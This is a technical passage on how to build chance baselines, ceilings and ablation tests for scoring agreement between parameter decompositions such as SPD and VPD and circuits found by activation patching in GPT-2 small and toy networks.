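$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{a}{k}\binom{N-a}{b-k}}{\binom{N}{b}},$$

and adding up $P(k)$ from the observed overlap upwards gives the p-value, the probability that a random list would do at least as well.

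Two lists of 26 heads drawn at random from 144 share $26\times 26/144=4.7$ heads on average, for a Jaccard score of about 0.10. They share 10 or more only about 0.5 percent of the time, so an overlap of 10 would be good evidence of agreement against this baseline. If both methods only ever pick heads from the same half of the network, whatever the task, the random lists should be drawn from those 72 heads instead. Those lists share 9.4 heads on average, for a Jaccard score of about 0.22, and they share 10 or more 47 percent of the time, so the same overlap is no evidence of agreement beyond the shared preference for that half.

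Chance overlap between sets of edges is usually tiny. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) compared 7,561 circuits found by varying the settings of circuit discovery on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small. Two random sets of $k$ edges drawn from $N$ have an expected Jaccard score of about $k/(2N-k)$, which is 0.003 at the median circuit size of 200 edges. Pairs of discovered circuits averaged 0.14, about 45 times chance, but the median pair scored only 0.04. Mahale concludes that beating chance at this scale is not evidence of much.

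The omega index's correction for chance, (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), works for any overlap score and gives 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the 10 shared heads, the corrected score is 0.15 if the pool is the whole network and 0.02 if the pool is half of it. When the lists differ in length, the 1 in the denominator should be replaced with the highest score possible for lists of those lengths.

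Cohen's kappa applies the same correction to yes-or-no judgements, and it can greatly lower the agreement score. Mahale also checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. The pairs agreed on 60 percent of examples, but kappa was only 0.015, because the circuits were right about equally often and agreed barely more than they would by chance.

### What to match

The hypergeometric test assumes that a random list could contain any unit in the pool. A matched random baseline is the agreement score of random weight groups that resemble the real ones in stated properties. Matching on each property rules out one uninteresting explanation for a high score.

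| Property to match | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Number of groups | Longer lists share more units |
| Layer | Both methods favour the same layers on every task |
| Matrix type | Both methods favour, say, output matrices over query matrices |
| Rank | Groups with more dimensions overlap more with everything |
| Norm | Both methods favour large weights |
| Firing frequency (the share of tokens on which a group matters) | Groups that matter on almost every token turn up for every task |

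The expected overlap is still easy to calculate when the random lists match the real ones in heads per layer. If layer $l$ has $N_l$ heads, of which the two lists contain $a_l$ and $b_l$, the lists share $\sum_l a_l b_l/N_l$ heads on average. For example, GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. If two lists of 26 heads each take 8, 8, 6 and 4 from the same four layers, they would share 15 heads on average by chance and score 0.41, so an actual overlap of 10 would be worse than random. To match several properties at once, it is simpler to sort all the groups into bins by those properties and replace each real group with a random one from its bin.

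A size-matched random baseline can still give a misleading result if the comparison pools circuits of different sizes. Mahale summarized each circuit in a short statement about its size and which layers dominate, then measured how often the statements for two circuits differed. They differed for 73 percent of pairs of real circuits and 68 percent of pairs of random circuits of the same sizes, so the real circuits looked less stable than random. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP, so all random circuits that large have the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with statements differing for 27 percent of real pairs and 42 percent of random pairs.

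A baseline can also be matched too closely. Layer 1 of the VPD model has only 15 live query subcomponents. Few of the others, if any, can match q:316, which matters almost everywhere, so a "random" replacement might have to be q:316 itself. If both methods correctly place a mechanism in layer 9, a baseline matched on layer gives them no credit for finding the layer. It seems best to match one more property at a time and report the baseline after each, which also shows which property accounts for most of the score.

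### Rotations, shuffles and rival groupings

Directions need a different kind of baseline. Head 8.6 in GPT-2 small can write to only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so even if two methods agree only on the head, their write directions lie in the same subspace. Two random directions in that subspace have a typical cosine of 0.10, ignoring sign, compared with 0.03 in the whole stream. A matched baseline rotates the decomposition's directions at random within the subspace, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. If the rotated directions match the circuit as well as the originals do, the two methods agree about the subspace but not about the directions inside it.

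For read directions, a plain rotation can be too easy a baseline to beat, because it often moves a group from a direction in which the activations vary a lot to one in which they hardly vary. To keep the variance of the group's activation the same, one can multiply each read direction by $C^{1/2}$, rotate it, and multiply the result by $C^{-1/2}$, where $C$ is the activations' covariance matrix within the subspace.

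Another baseline keeps the total weights the same and changes only how they are split into groups. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the write and read directions of the selected groups in one matrix, then for any rotation $M$ the columns of $UM$ and $VM$ define new groups with the same sum. If the new groups score as well as the originals, the decomposition found the right weights, but the score doesn't support the way it divided them.

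Shuffling the task labels tests whether the agreement is specific to the task. This requires a circuit and a selection of weight groups for each of several tasks. The test compares the average score when every circuit is paired with its own task's selection to the average under every other pairing. Shuffling preserves the size and layers of every circuit and selection, and any tendency of units to appear together. With three tasks there are only six pairings, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. With four it can reach 1/24, and with five 1/120. If the tasks share mechanisms, the wrong pairs will agree too, which makes the test harder to pass. A version that takes more compute shuffles the correct answers among the prompts and reruns circuit discovery, which gives a circuit for a task the model never learned.

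Running both methods on an untrained network measures how much agreement comes from the architecture and the methods alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) cites earlier evidence that interpretability methods are prone to "dead salmon" artefacts, named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. An untrained network can't perform the task, so one has to fix the circuit's size instead of its faithfulness. This baseline is easy to beat, because almost any structure that training produces could raise the score.

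A harder test is to replace the decomposition with neurons, heads, the largest individual weights, or the singular vectors of each matrix, and score each in the same way. Singular vectors are a strong baseline on the "Mary and John" task, where Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a single singular component of a head's weights can carry a known edge. If singular vectors score as high as SPD or VPD, the extra training hasn't improved the match. Heads are an unfair baseline when the circuit's nodes are heads, because they match it by definition.

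### Repeating the search

Most agreement scores involve a search, whether for the closest counterpart of each group, the best union or the best cut-off, so the random baseline has to include the same search. One random list has a 0.5 percent probability of sharing 10 of 26 heads, but if someone tries 100 independent random lists and keeps the best, the probability rises to 42 percent.

The effect is just as large for directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.03, but the closest of 1,000 random directions to a given direction will have a cosine of about 0.12. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for this when they compare VPD runs with different seeds. For their baseline, they find the closest match for each subcomponent in untrained decompositions, just as they do for trained ones. The average cosine is 0.13 for both read and write directions. Comparing the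 trained runs with 0.03 instead would overstate how far their similarity exceeds chance.

For unions, each random draw needs its own search over subsets, with the same penalty per group and the same stopping rule as the search over the real groups. If $m$ of the $n$ random draws score at least as high as the real groups, the p-value is $(m+1)/(n+1)$, so a hundred draws can't give a p-value below about 0.01.

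### Random subspaces

Projection overlap also has a simple expected value. Let $P_A$ be the matrix that projects onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. No direction is special, so on average $P_A$ is a multiple of the identity, and since its trace is $k$, that multiple is $k/d$. For a fixed subspace of dimension $l$ with projection $P_B$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\operatorname{tr}(P_AP_B)=\frac{k}{d}\operatorname{tr}(P_B)=\frac{kl}{d}.$$

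Dividing by the smaller dimension gives an expected overlap of $\max(k,l)/d$. For two subspaces of equal dimension, this is their dimension divided by $d$. The heads in the VPD model have 128 dimensions in a stream of 768, so two unrelated heads overlap by 128/768, or 0.17.

Bushnaq and colleagues used Gram matrices for their own comparison of heads, which gives a slightly lower baseline. They derive

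$$\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{d_{\text{model}}+d_{\text{head}}+1}=\frac{128}{897}=0.143$$

for heads with random normal weights, and a simulation with 1,000 pairs of random matrices gave the same value. The difference arises because a random matrix is stronger in some of its 128 directions than in others. In this measure it behaves like a matrix with about 110 equally strong directions, and 110/768 is 0.143.

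Data weighting can raise the baseline a lot. If the activations vary in only a few directions, two unrelated heads will both respond mainly to those directions. Bushnaq and colleagues found no exact formula for this case, so they estimate the baseline by simulation. They weight each random matrix by the activations, as they do for the real heads, and then compare Gram matrices as before. The result depends on the dataset, so there is no standard baseline value.

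The approximation behind the unweighted formula still gives a rough idea for the read side. It leads to

$$\frac{d_{\text{head}}}{r+d_{\text{head}}+1},\qquad r=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)},$$

where $r$ is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. If they vary equally in all 768, this is 0.143 again. If $r$ is only 100, the baseline is about 0.56. A data-weighted similarity of 0.5 between two heads could therefore be no better than chance.

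### Testing circuits against random circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) ran a similar kind of test on circuits alone. They point out that the original "Mary and John" circuit came with a faithfulness score of 0.2, which is hard to interpret without a comparison. They tested that circuit and five others. Two of the five were built by hand into small transformers, and researchers had discovered the other three in trained models: an induction circuit, one that completes Python docstrings, and one that predicts a later year after a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19".

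Each random circuit is made of random walks through the network from input to output, added until the circuit has the required number of edges. This is a fairer comparison than picking edges at random, since many of those edges would not be part of a complete path through the circuit.

In the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues check whether the real circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90 percent of random circuits. At their significance level, it has to beat 96 out of 100. The "Mary and John" and year circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90 percent of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits with 30 percent. Shi and colleagues also estimated how often a random circuit of each size would contain the entire real circuit. Random circuits began to perform as well as the real ones at roughly the sizes where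 that became likely, as one would expect if the real circuits produce most of the behaviour.

The necessity test compared deleting the discovered circuit with deleting a random circuit of the same size. When the random circuit came from the rest of the model, deleting the discovered circuit did more damage in all four cases. When the random circuit could come from anywhere in the model, this held for all but the docstring circuit.

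In their necessity tests, Shi and colleagues found that deleting the whole model did less damage than deleting the circuit alone on the "Mary and John" and year tasks. This happened when they replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that damage from deletion isn't enough to judge a circuit. For an agreement score, the random groups should at least go through the same kind of ablation as the real ones.

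Beating random circuits is still a weak test. Three stricter tests check whether the circuit performs as well as the model, whether deleting it removes all trace of the behaviour, and whether it contains unnecessary edges. The hand-built circuits passed all three. The induction circuit passed the last two, and the docstring circuit passed only the last. The year and "Mary and John" circuits passed none, and about half the edges in the first and a fifth in the second could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. A decomposition that omits those edges has lower recall, even though it may be right to omit them.

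One can apply the idea to agreement by scoring the decomposition's selection against the real circuit and against 100 circuits grown by random walks. The random circuits match the real circuit's size and connectedness, but not its layers or its mix of heads and MLPs, so they complement the matched baselines but can't replace them.

### Counting tasks, not edges

Edges tend to enter a circuit in groups, so a comparison over 32,491 edges has a smaller effective sample size than the hypergeometric test assumes. An edge into a head is of little use without an edge out of it, and when a head is important, many of its edges tend to get high scores.

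Two lists of 200 edges in GPT-2 small should share 1.2 edges by chance. But if each list happens to include 60 of the 298 edges that leave head 3.0, random choices among those 298 would produce about 12 shared edges. The hypergeometric test gives that overlap a p-value below one in ten million, although it reflects only the importance of head 3.0 in both lists.

More edges from the same task also can't show that the two methods agree in general. Each task gives only one observation for the claim that VPD finds the same mechanisms as patching. Scoring above the matched baseline on all five of five tasks has a p-value of 1/32, assuming each task had an even chance of landing above it. The tasks also have to be reasonably different, and "The princess lost her crown" and "The lady lost her crown" hardly count as two tasks.

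Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling tasks. Mahale similarly resamples the 7,561 circuits instead of the 28.6 million pairs they form, because pairs that share a circuit aren't independent. Mahale also doesn't report p-values across settings, because a planned grid of settings isn't a random sample. With only three or four tasks, an interval will be wide or unreliable, and listing each task's score next to its baseline is more informative.

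### How well VPD agrees with itself

A perfect score is not a realistic target if a method gives different results each time it runs. In the VPD seed comparison mentioned above, the average best cosine is well above its untrained baseline but far below 1.

| Part of the subcomponent | Between trained runs | At initialisation | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write direction | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
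| Read direction | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Whole rank-one matrix | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Some of this may come from VPD's training objective, which concerns the model's final output. Transcoders trained for the same objective had a similar score of 0.44, while transcoders trained to reconstruct each layer's activations reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these numbers. They think there may be a range of equally good decompositions instead of a single correct one, in which case two runs could differ without either being wrong.

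It is tempting to treat 0.28 as the highest score a circuit could get against VPD, but that isn't quite right. Suppose a true direction $t$ exists, and each run finds $t$ plus independent errors. If each run has a cosine of $c$ with $t$, two runs have a cosine of about $c^2$ with each other. A self-agreement of 0.28 would then allow a cosine of $\sqrt{0.28}=0.53$ with the truth. If the circuit side has errors too, the expected agreement between the methods is

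$$\sqrt{r_D\,r_C},$$

where $r_D$ and $r_C$ are the self-agreement of the decomposition and the circuit, both measured with the same score. With $r_D=0.28$ and $r_C=0.8$, this gives 0.47. Shared errors can push the actual score higher. For Jaccard scores the formula is only a rough guide.

An average over all subcomponents may also hide large differences between them, since some might reappear almost exactly in every run and others not at all. A ceiling for a particular task should therefore come from decomposing the model again with new seeds and repeating the selection for that task.

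### How well circuits agree with themselves

Méloux and colleagues measured the stability of circuits found by edge attribution patching with averaged gradients in GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Mahale varied far more settings and found much lower stability.

| What changed between runs | Average Jaccard score |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.56 |
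| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |
| Discovery settings (Mahale) | 0.14 |

Resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones does. Resampling with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37 percent of the originals, so it has the effect of a smaller dataset. The rows also aren't strictly comparable, since the paraphrasing row leaves out the subject–verb agreement task. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach 0.8 under resampling to be called stable, and their own average is well below that.

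Part of the instability comes from the prompts. When Méloux and colleagues patched each edge exactly, without gradients, an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With the gradient approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. Because a circuit keeps only the top-scoring edges, small changes in the scores can produce a different circuit.

Changing the settings reduces agreement more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two variants of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the year task. Their Jaccard score was 0.086, which implies that they shared only three edges. But circuits of those sizes can't score above 0.36, so part of the disagreement comes from how many edges each variant kept.

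Better methods can raise the ceiling. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) average gradients over steps between the corrupted and the clean input, weighting each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. The usual method weights every step equally. Over four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the circuits found with the new weighting overlapped at least as much as those from the usual method, and often more.

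*Certified Circuits* (2026), which studies image classifiers, repeats circuit discovery under many random deletions and includes a component only if it turns up often enough, leaving borderline components undecided. Over 40 seeds, the circuits were very similar even for the least stable image classes, partly because the method leaves out components that would otherwise change from run to run. A decomposition might still contain the undecided components, so it seems fairer to exclude them from the agreement score than to count them as errors.

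Wu and colleagues also found that the wording of a prompt can change the circuit far more than paraphrasing does on average. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which may hide such differences. A ceiling measured on one template is a poor guide to a comparison that uses another.

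The right ceiling depends on the claim. If both methods use the same prompts and the settings are fixed in advance, resampling the prompts gives a suitable ceiling. If the claim is that the decomposition matches the circuit for a task, whatever method finds the circuit, Mahale's 0.14 is closer to the right ceiling. That figure comes from one model and one task, and it averages over circuits of 10 to 10,000 edges, so a comparison at equal sizes could give a different result.

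With a baseline and a ceiling, one can rescale the score:

$$\frac{\text{observed}-\text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{baseline}}.$$

A score of 0.30 becomes 0.38 when rescaled between a baseline of 0.15 and a ceiling of 0.55. With a ceiling of 0.35, it would become 0.75. Since ceilings are so uncertain, the three original numbers belong next to the rescaled one.

### The princess and the prince

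As a rough reference for Jaccard scores, the VPD graphs for the princess and prince prompts have 150 and 160 nodes, with 95 in common, which gives a score of 0.44.

The search could choose only among the roughly 600 subcomponents that already mattered on each prompt, so the random baseline should draw from the same pool. Chance would explain little of the agreement if the pool were every subcomponent at every position. But two graphs drawn at random from the same 600 would share 40 nodes and score 0.15, which makes the chance-corrected score about 0.35. Matching on firing frequency would probably lower the corrected score further, because subcomponents that matter on almost every token are likely to be in both graphs.

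The 0.44 isn't a ceiling, because the prompts have different subjects and answers. Running the search twice on the same prompt should give a higher score. Both graphs also come from the same decomposition, so the comparison leaves out variation between seeds.

Despite their overlap, the two graphs differ in subcomponents that determine the predicted pronoun. Pruning with plain masks left six subcomponents for each prompt. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his" instead of "her". A patched circuit for the princess prompt that scored 0.44 against the princess graph might therefore match only what the two prompts share, such as the detection of "lost" as a verb. To show that it captures the choice of "her", it would have to match the princess graph clearly better than the prince graph.

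## Checking the score against known mechanisms and ablations

A low agreement score can mean that the parameter-space decomposition and the activation-space circuit differ, or that the score is badly designed. Testing the score on a network with a planted mechanism can distinguish these explanations, because whoever built the network knows both the correct circuit and the correct weight groups.

### Planted changes

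Suppose a planted mechanism has four connections, and the weights behind each connection form one group of 25 units. Comparing the correct circuit with the correct groups should give a perfect score. We then damage the list of groups in a known way and recompute the score. For the Jaccard column below, we match groups one to one and accept any match with a Frobenius cosine above 0.5.

| Change to the groups | Jaccard, counting groups | Coverage | Purity | Fragmentation |
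|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Drop one group, and with it one edge | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Split one group into two parallel halves | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| Merge one group with an unrelated one of equal size | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Add an unrelated group of equal size | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 4.0 |

The Jaccard score doesn't change under the merger, because a group that is half unrelated still has a cosine of about 0.71 with the original. It also scores a harmless split no higher than an unrelated addition. Purity detects the merger but has the same value for the addition, so the number of groups is also needed to tell them apart. Fragmentation drops when a group is missing, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement.

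The score should also worsen steadily as the damage grows. Adding one, two and four unrelated groups lowers purity to 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50. Some changes should not affect the score, such as reordering the groups, flipping the signs of both directions in a subcomponent, or making its read direction ten times longer and its write direction ten times shorter.

Editing the list tests only the scoring formula. Testing the whole procedure requires running both methods on the planted network, with the cut-offs and translation intended for the real model. Deleting a connection from the network itself should then remove it from both descriptions and leave the score unchanged. If the score falls, at least one method's description includes something that the network no longer contains.

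### What APD, SPD and L3D recovered

The usual test case for parameter decomposition is a toy model of superposition, which squeezes many input features through fewer hidden dimensions and reconstructs them as

$$\hat{x}=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

Only a few features are active on any input, and column $j$ of $W$ matters only if feature $j$ is active. The natural mechanisms are therefore the columns. Braun and colleagues measured how well APD recovered them with the mean max cosine similarity,

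$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_c\,\cos\big(P_{c,:j},\,W_{:j}\big),$$

where $P_{c,:j}$ is column $j$ of part $c$. Because cosines ignore size, they also reported the average length of each best-matching column divided by the length of the true one. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same measures for SPD.

| Toy model | APD cosine | APD length ratio | SPD cosine | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
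| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD found the right directions but made the parts 7 to 11 percent too short, and SPD mostly corrected the lengths. These numbers alone are weaker evidence than they look, because both measures would also be exactly 1 if a method returned $W$ undivided, as a single part. Every column would then match itself, so the measures would fail the merger test above. SPD is mostly protected from merging because each of its parts is a rank-one matrix, which can't contain columns that point in different directions. For APD, the evidence against merging comes from plots of the individual parts, which show one feature each.

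Bushnaq and colleagues also tested for needless splitting. They inserted an identity matrix between the two halves of the toy model, so that the hidden layer passes its input along unchanged. For five features in two dimensions, the correct decomposition has five subcomponents for $W$ and two for the identity matrix. SPD found those seven when given 20 for each matrix. APD failed on this model.

A harder toy model computes $x_i+\operatorname{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. APD and SPD both divided the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one per input. APD also divided the second matrix, which reads from the neurons, into about 100 parts, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that are always active together and so form one mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure beforehand which answer to expect, but now think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen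 number of active parts. They also report that SPD splits the second matrix into roughly one subcomponent per input if its sparsity penalty is too high. Although this trained network is easier to understand than a language model, it is a poor calibration standard, because nobody built in its mechanisms by hand and the supposedly correct answer depends partly on one of the methods under test.

Chrisman and colleagues report different measures for L3D, mainly the error in reconstructing gradients. In a toy model with five features in two dimensions, the error was 19 percent, although the learned directions were almost parallel to the true ones. They attribute the error to interference between features that are active together. In a second toy model, ten inputs pass through five hidden dimensions and come out as weighted sums, so the mechanisms share weights. The error was 6.4 percent, and the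 coefficients they derived from L3D's directions correlated with the true ones at $r^2=0.92$. In a network that squares its inputs, L3D found one direction for each of the five inputs, but the error was 32 percent. They attribute much of this error to a setting that allowed less than one direction per input on average.

Reconstruction error can therefore be high when the mechanisms are right, and it can be uninformative about their rank. Chrisman and colleagues trained a model whose 30 inputs switch on and off in six sets of five, which should produce six mechanisms of rank five. Given eight slots and a rank of three, L3D found one direction for each set and left the other two slots unused. Rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones, so the error gave little indication of the true rank.

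### Interference weights

Toy models of superposition also contain connections that no one intended. If the five columns of $W$ have length 1 and form a regular pentagon, $W^\top W$ has five entries of 1, which connect each feature to itself. The other 20 entries are either 0.31 or −0.81, and are nonzero only because five features can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. A score that translates edges into products of weights could count a match on one of these side effects as agreement.

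Researchers at Anthropic looked for the same thing in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (Turner, Wu and Batson, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). The model has about 331 million connections when written out as virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. They call a connection interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

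Effectiveness is how much a connection changes the output distribution, estimated with the Fisher matrix, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it. In an earlier toy model, a small network learned to imitate a larger, sparse network with a known circuit. A connection's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to that circuit, so helpfulness is a reasonable candidate for checking disputed edges in real models.

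Applying it there is harder. Helpful and harmful connections occur at every size, so the largest weights aren't reliably the useful ones. Nearly all of the most effective connections are helpful, but the middle range is a mix of helpful and harmful ones. There is also no obvious cutoff. Keeping 90 percent of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4 percent of the connections (about 8 million), while keeping 99 percent would take 13.6 percent (about 45 million). A single connection usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it can take a lot of text to establish even whether it helps or hurts overall.

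The loss test also suits edges better than weight groups. The Transformer Circuits Thread note points out that removing one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original parameters. One can remove a subcomponent from the weights, but its products with later subcomponents will include interference too. Cao and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying the dot product between two components by a measure of how much they act on the same data. This removes pairs that never act together, but not necessarily a connection like the one from "IN" to "utions", which is harmful whenever "IN" appears.

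Parameter decomposition is supposed to separate intended connections from interference, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that nobody has tested this against a ground truth with a known amount of interference. A planted benchmark for agreement scores should therefore include large, useless connections and check that matching one doesn't raise the score.

### Compiled and semi-synthetic networks

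Tracr and InterpBench both provide transformers whose circuits are known. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so whoever writes the program knows what every head and MLP does. InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, is a set of semi-synthetic transformers, each trained to follow a specified circuit while keeping its weights closer to those of an ordinary network than Tracr's are.

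Tracr is the better choice for checking the translation from edges to weights, since the compiler determines both. However, its weights are unusually tidy, with separate variables in separate directions of the residual stream, so a score could work well there and still fail on a model with superposition. Multiplying neighbouring weight matrices by a rotation and its inverse makes the test harder. This hides the tidy axes without changing what the network computes, provided there is no nonlinearity between the matrices.

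InterpBench suits the next stage, but its ground truth identifies only the heads and MLPs in the circuit, without specifying a correct set of rank-one subcomponents inside them. It can therefore test whether a decomposition finds the right components, but not whether it divides their weights correctly. Testing that would require planting the individual read and write directions as well. Christensen and Smith's toy induction model is an intermediate case, since its expected algorithm is well known but its weights came from ordinary training.

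### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a complete search can't always identify one correct circuit. Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that has to tell whether they differ. It has four hidden neurons:

$$A=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad B=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),$$
$$C=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad D=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

The output is $A+B+C-2D$, and the network answers "different" if this is above 0.5.

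| Contribution to the output | Inputs 0, 0 | Inputs 1, 0 | Inputs 0, 1 | Inputs 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $C$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $-2D$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Four neurons have only 16 subsets, so we can test them all, setting the omitted neurons to zero. Six subsets answer correctly on every input. The two smallest are $\{A,B\}$ and $\{C,D\}$, which share no neurons. If one method returned the first and another the second, their Jaccard score would be 0, although both had found a minimal circuit with perfect accuracy.

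A stricter test, which lets an adversary restore any omitted neuron, removes some of the ambiguity. The set $\{A,B\}$ fails because restoring $C$ without $D$ gives an output of 2 when both inputs are 1. The set $\{C,D\}$ passes because $A$ and $B$ never push the output towards a wrong answer, and $\{A,B,D\}$ also passes. Neither passing set can lose a neuron without failing, but their Jaccard score is 0.25, so some disagreement remains.

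SPD requires still more, because it has to preserve the exact output. If its weight groups were these four neurons, it would need $A$ and $C$ for one input pair, $B$ and $C$ for another, and $C$ and $D$ when both inputs are 1. Over all inputs, it would therefore report all four neurons. Against a two-neuron circuit, that gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, even though neither the decomposition nor the circuit is wrong.

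Searching over edges instead of neurons gives this network 4,096 subgraphs, which a computer can still check almost instantly. For networks of this size, it makes sense to score the decomposition against every minimal circuit and report the full range. Reporting only the best match would overstate agreement unless the random baseline is also scored on its best match. GPT-2 small is too large for an exhaustive search, but repeating circuit discovery from different starting points can at least show whether several quite different circuits pass.

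### Ablating four parts

When a circuit and a decomposition disagree in a real model, ablation can show which of the disputed weights matter. Researchers first translate both into the same units and sort the units into four groups: shared, decomposition-only, circuit-only and neither. They then ablate each group in the same way, with the same prompts and metric.

For a subcomponent, this means replacing the number $v_c^\top x$ with its value on a paired prompt, with its mean, or with zero, just as circuit researchers do with a head's output. If the units are pairs of subcomponents, one replaces only what the first passes to the second. Let $b$ be the full model's score on the task, $b'$ its score when all four parts are ablated, and $m(P)$ its score when only part $P$ is ablated. The damage is

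$$e(P)=\frac{b-m(P)}{b-b'},$$

which is 0 if the part makes no difference and 1 if removing it does as much damage as removing everything.

The four parts give only 16 combinations to ablate, so one can run them all. These include the usual faithfulness tests. Ablating the circuit-only part and the units in neither description tests the decomposition's selection, while ablating the decomposition-only part and the units in neither description tests the circuit. Ablating everything but the shared part shows whether the overlap is enough by itself.

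| Which ablations do damage | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shared part | Both methods found the mechanism, and the other units on their lists matter little for this task | Whether stricter cut-offs remove the extra units |
| The shared and decomposition-only parts | The circuit is incomplete, perhaps because paired prompts cancelled something | The circuit found with general-text means |
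| The shared and circuit-only parts | The decomposition or the translation lost something | A lower cut-off and a second translation |
| The units in neither description | Both are incomplete, or the ablation pushes the network into unusual states | Random samples of those units, and another replacement value |
| The two disputed parts together, but neither alone | Each description contains one of two redundant routes | Each route with the other removed |

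The four-neuron network gives the last pattern if the circuit is $\{A,B\}$ and the decomposition selects $\{C,D\}$. Removing either pair leaves every output correct, but removing both makes the network output "same" every time. An overlap of zero therefore doesn't show that either description is wrong.

Units that appear in neither description may make up more than 95 percent of the network, and removing that many can cause damage for reasons unrelated to the task. Comparing each part with random sets of the same size can help account for this. Ablating random halves of each part can also reveal units whose effects cancel.

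Braun and colleagues used a similar test on APD's parts in the toy model with 50 neurons. For each input, they ablated a random half of the parts, either sparing or including the ones responsible for the active inputs. The error usually rose only slightly when they spared the responsible parts, but it rose a lot when they ablated them. In both cases the errors formed two clusters, because some parts also served a second function. Ablating such a part raised the error whenever an input needed that function, even though the test had classed the part as irrelevant. In a comparison with a circuit, a part like this would appear in the decomposition-only set for one task, but ablating it would do damage on another, so it helps to record the damage on unrelated tasks too.

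### High overlap, poor faithfulness

Overlap can't replace these tests. Some of the circuits that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2024 matched most of a reference circuit's nodes and still failed. On the "Mary and John" task, circuits found by real patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those found by either gradient method levelled off at about 0.6 with the usual metric.

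For subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching failed completely on smaller circuits. Many of the selected heads had no incoming edge, so the researchers had to discard them, which left nothing at 100 and 200 edges. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP. A count of shared edges can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour. If that edge were removed from a 1,000-edge circuit, the original and the reduced circuit would have a Jaccard score of 0.999, but the original might work while the reduced one failed.

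Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Across all pairs, faithfulness correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. These correlations are high partly because the data include nearly identical circuits that work on each other's tasks and circuits with almost no overlap that don't. Overlap predicted faithfulness much less well for pairs between these extremes. Two versions of the task about later years, one with prices and one with number sequences, had a node overlap of 0.64, and each circuit worked well on the other's task. The capital and category circuits overlapped almost as much, but only the category circuit worked reasonably well on the other's task. Most agreement scores between a decomposition and a circuit will probably fall in this middle range.

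These results compare circuits with circuits, so the correlations may not hold for weight groups. The same failures can still occur there, because a few missing units can matter more than hundreds of shared ones in either kind of description.

### Errors in the reference circuit

It is tempting to treat a published circuit as the answer key, but many circuits rely on the estimates of attribution patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors. If patching changes a component's activation by $\delta$, the estimate uses only the slope of the output metric. The error is

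$$E=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\text{higher-order terms},$$

where $H$ here is the Hessian with respect to that activation. Most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds, and it has almost no correlation with the curvature at the component itself.

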